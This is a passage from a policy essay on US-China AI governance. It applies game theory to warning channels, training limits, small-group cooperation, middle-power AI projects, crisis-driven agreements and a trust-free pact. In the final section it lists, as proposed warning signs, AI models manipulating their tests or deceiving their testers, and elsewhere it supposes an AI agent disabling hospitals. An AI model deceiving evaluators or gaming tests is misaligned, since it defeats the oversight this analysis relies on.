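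Neither side could settle the question with statistics. Downs and colleagues admitted that nobody can observe the agreements governments decided not to make, and that they had chosen their cases as counterexamples. They also accepted that new technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement had. Duck of Minerva (2013) describes a middle position, that treaties can give domestic groups a reason to press their government to comply. This works best where such groups can campaign freely, so it would probably put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing.

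A warning channel mostly fits the view of Chayes and Chayes. The United States and China would both want to prevent a war over a software fault, so a channel would require them to give up little. It mainly lacks an agreed procedure. Once officials had a standing rule to send warnings, those who wanted to wait would have to argue for an exception. The hotline shows that such an arrangement can last. Washington and Moscow used it again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* lists agreements to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

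Some warnings would be harder to share, however, because they would reveal a secret or embarrass a company. China also left phone calls unanswered for reasons other than a lack of money or skill. A channel could therefore handle many minor incidents well and still fail in a major one.

A limit on training is a much deeper commitment, since each government would have to give up profits and perhaps a strategic advantage. A developer could keep working in secret, as the naval powers did. Downs and colleagues have the better argument here, and ten successful years of warnings would be little evidence that such a limit would hold.

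The history of oil tanker regulation suggests how to design a limit that can be checked. From 1954 governments restricted how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but ships commonly released several times the legal amount because nobody was watching. After 1978 governments required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for these in port, and a day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Nearly all owners complied. A rule about large groups of AI chips would similarly be easier to check than a promise about what developers do with them. But nobody could penalize the United States or China the way ports could penalize tanker operators, so the main penalty for breaking the rule would still be that the other side stopped complying.

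### The smallest group that gains

The model above has two players, but several countries could ignore a limit on training and still enjoy the safety it brought. Economists call this free-riding. Some scholars once thought that only a dominant state could overcome it, because such a state gains enough to justify providing the benefit by itself. Their examples were Britain's support for open trade in the late nineteenth century and America's after 1945.

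In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that a small group could do the same. This depends on whether some number of states would gain by cooperating with one another even if all the others free-ride. Suppose there are ten equal states, and each state that exercises restraint loses 5 but gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 2 each.

| States that restrain themselves | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain |
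|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 − 5 = 15 | – |

The smallest group that gains has three members, and it is fairly stable. If one member leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop and everyone gets 0. The member that left has therefore given up a gain of 1. With four members, any one could leave and receive 6 instead of 3, because the other three would still gain by continuing. All ten states would be better off with full membership, but each would be tempted to leave.

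This example assumes that outsiders do no harm, but with AI they might use the pause to catch up. If each outsider's progress cost every member 0.2, each member of a group of three would lose 1.4 to the seven outsiders, turning its gain of 1 into a loss of 0.4. The group would then need a fourth member. The smallest workable group could therefore grow as training becomes cheaper and more countries can build dangerous systems.

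Other scholars disputed parts of Snidal's argument. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation could outlast a dominant state but called his defence of the idea "ill-founded" and offered another model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought critics of the older theory had overstated their case. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a group of great powers can manage economic crises together, but only if they have both enough power and an institutional arrangement.

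The right size of a directorate therefore depends on the task. Two members are enough for warnings between Washington and Beijing. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons needs Russia too. For a limit on training, two might be enough at first, since the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. But they would soon need help from the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and those countries may be reluctant to help a small group that has given them no say.

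### What outsiders can do

Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to build frontier AI together. They argue that a country on its own must either use less AI and fall behind, or depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners could withdraw them or use them to collect its data. A joint project would share the cost of training, as Airbus shared the cost of building aircraft.

Their figures show how far such a group would be behind the United States in computing capacity. In October 2025 the United States had capacity equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if all five opened on time with 100,000 chips each, they would have less than half the number that the United States had in 2025.

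Money is also a problem. The memo projects that a leading chip cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028 and a single leading training run $6.6 billion. The EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for roughly one such cluster. By comparison, the largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a group could specialise in reliable systems and spend money more efficiently, as the French developer Mistral and China's DeepSeek have done. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of those 87 already work in the United States, though, and may not want to leave.

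A joint project could probably produce a useful model somewhat behind the best ones. Its members would be harder to cut off and would have something to bargain with. But another developer near the frontier would make a limit on training harder to keep, because Washington and Beijing would each have one more rival to watch. The group could reduce this problem by promising in advance to accept any limit that the United States and China accepted, provided its own inspectors could help check compliance.

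Countries that don't build frontier models can also influence AI rules. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and finds that these bodies are converging on similar aims, such as making AI decisions open to challenge, though their methods differ. He thinks that bodies like the Association of Southeast Asian Nations gain influence by hosting the talks where rules take shape. That is plausible for rules on how people use AI, but it is weaker evidence about restraint in frontier development, since most of these governments have no frontier models to restrain. They may be more useful there as intermediaries. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggests Singapore for this role, which it has played in cyber security talks.

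### Does coordination need a crisis?

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress "may only become possible" once the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. They point out that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to agreements on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they do not hope for one.

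Some of the cases in the table support them. The hotline talks made no progress until after the Cuban missile crisis. The US and Soviet navies agreed on rules at sea after years of collisions. The American and Chinese dialogue of September 2026 followed a summer of alarming incidents, though none was a catastrophe.

But the paper examines three crises in detail, and a study of crises cannot show that agreement is impossible without a crisis. Governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in 1967 and off the seabed in 1971, before anyone had stationed them there. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons without a disaster to prompt them. These were shallow promises in Downs and colleagues' sense. The claim that agreement requires a crisis is more convincing for deep agreements, although a new Soviet leader probably did more than any disaster to produce the 1987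 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles.

Crises can also divide governments, as the shooting down of the Chinese balloon did in 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe the response to COVID-19 as fragmented. They give a mixed account of WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in 2017. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to reforms there, but it produced little international governance because no institution had authority over it or a plan ready.

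They think the financial crisis produced more cooperation partly because it hurt all the major economies at once and experts understood how it spread. Neither condition would hold if an American AI agent disabled Chinese hospitals. China would bear the damage, and the two governments might disagree about the cause for weeks.

In the model, a crisis helps if it convinces governments that R is higher, or P lower, than they had thought. It might instead convince them that T is higher, because a government that had just seen an AI system defeat another country's defences might want one of its own. A crisis also doesn't by itself shorten the time needed to detect cheating. That is a good reason to follow the paper's advice to prepare draft agreements, shutdown procedures and contacts between experts now, whether or not a crisis comes.

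### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments could reach a useful agreement sooner. In her view, Washington and Beijing need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid and when to slow down, not on privacy, censorship or military AI.

She proposes that they choose warning signs in advance. These could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in the computing power a developer uses. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause certain work before reaching it. She accepts that nobody can verify this perfectly. The aim would be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious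 enough that complying is the sensible choice.

In a repeated game, an agreement can hold without trust as long as each side expects the other to detect violations and respond in time. The Incidents at Sea agreement worked in much this way between navies that planned to fight each other.

Some of her warning signs are much easier for a rival to see than others. Outsiders can measure computing power fairly well, but only people inside a laboratory would know how much research its models were doing, or whether a model had tried to deceive its testers. For the last two, governments would have to take each other's word or let outside evaluators in.

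Timing is a more serious difficulty. The two sides would sign the pact when the dangerous ability still seemed some way off, but they would have to pause when it was close and the gain from reaching it alone looked largest. If T rose from 5 to 9 in between, the longest detection delay the pact could survive would fall from six months to two. Both governments might easily keep the agreement for years and then break it when they had to pause. Wagman is right to want early warning signs, because they would start the pause while T was still fairly low. The two sides would also need to have their inspectors in place before the first sign appeared, since a government that thinks it is about to win has little reason to let them in.
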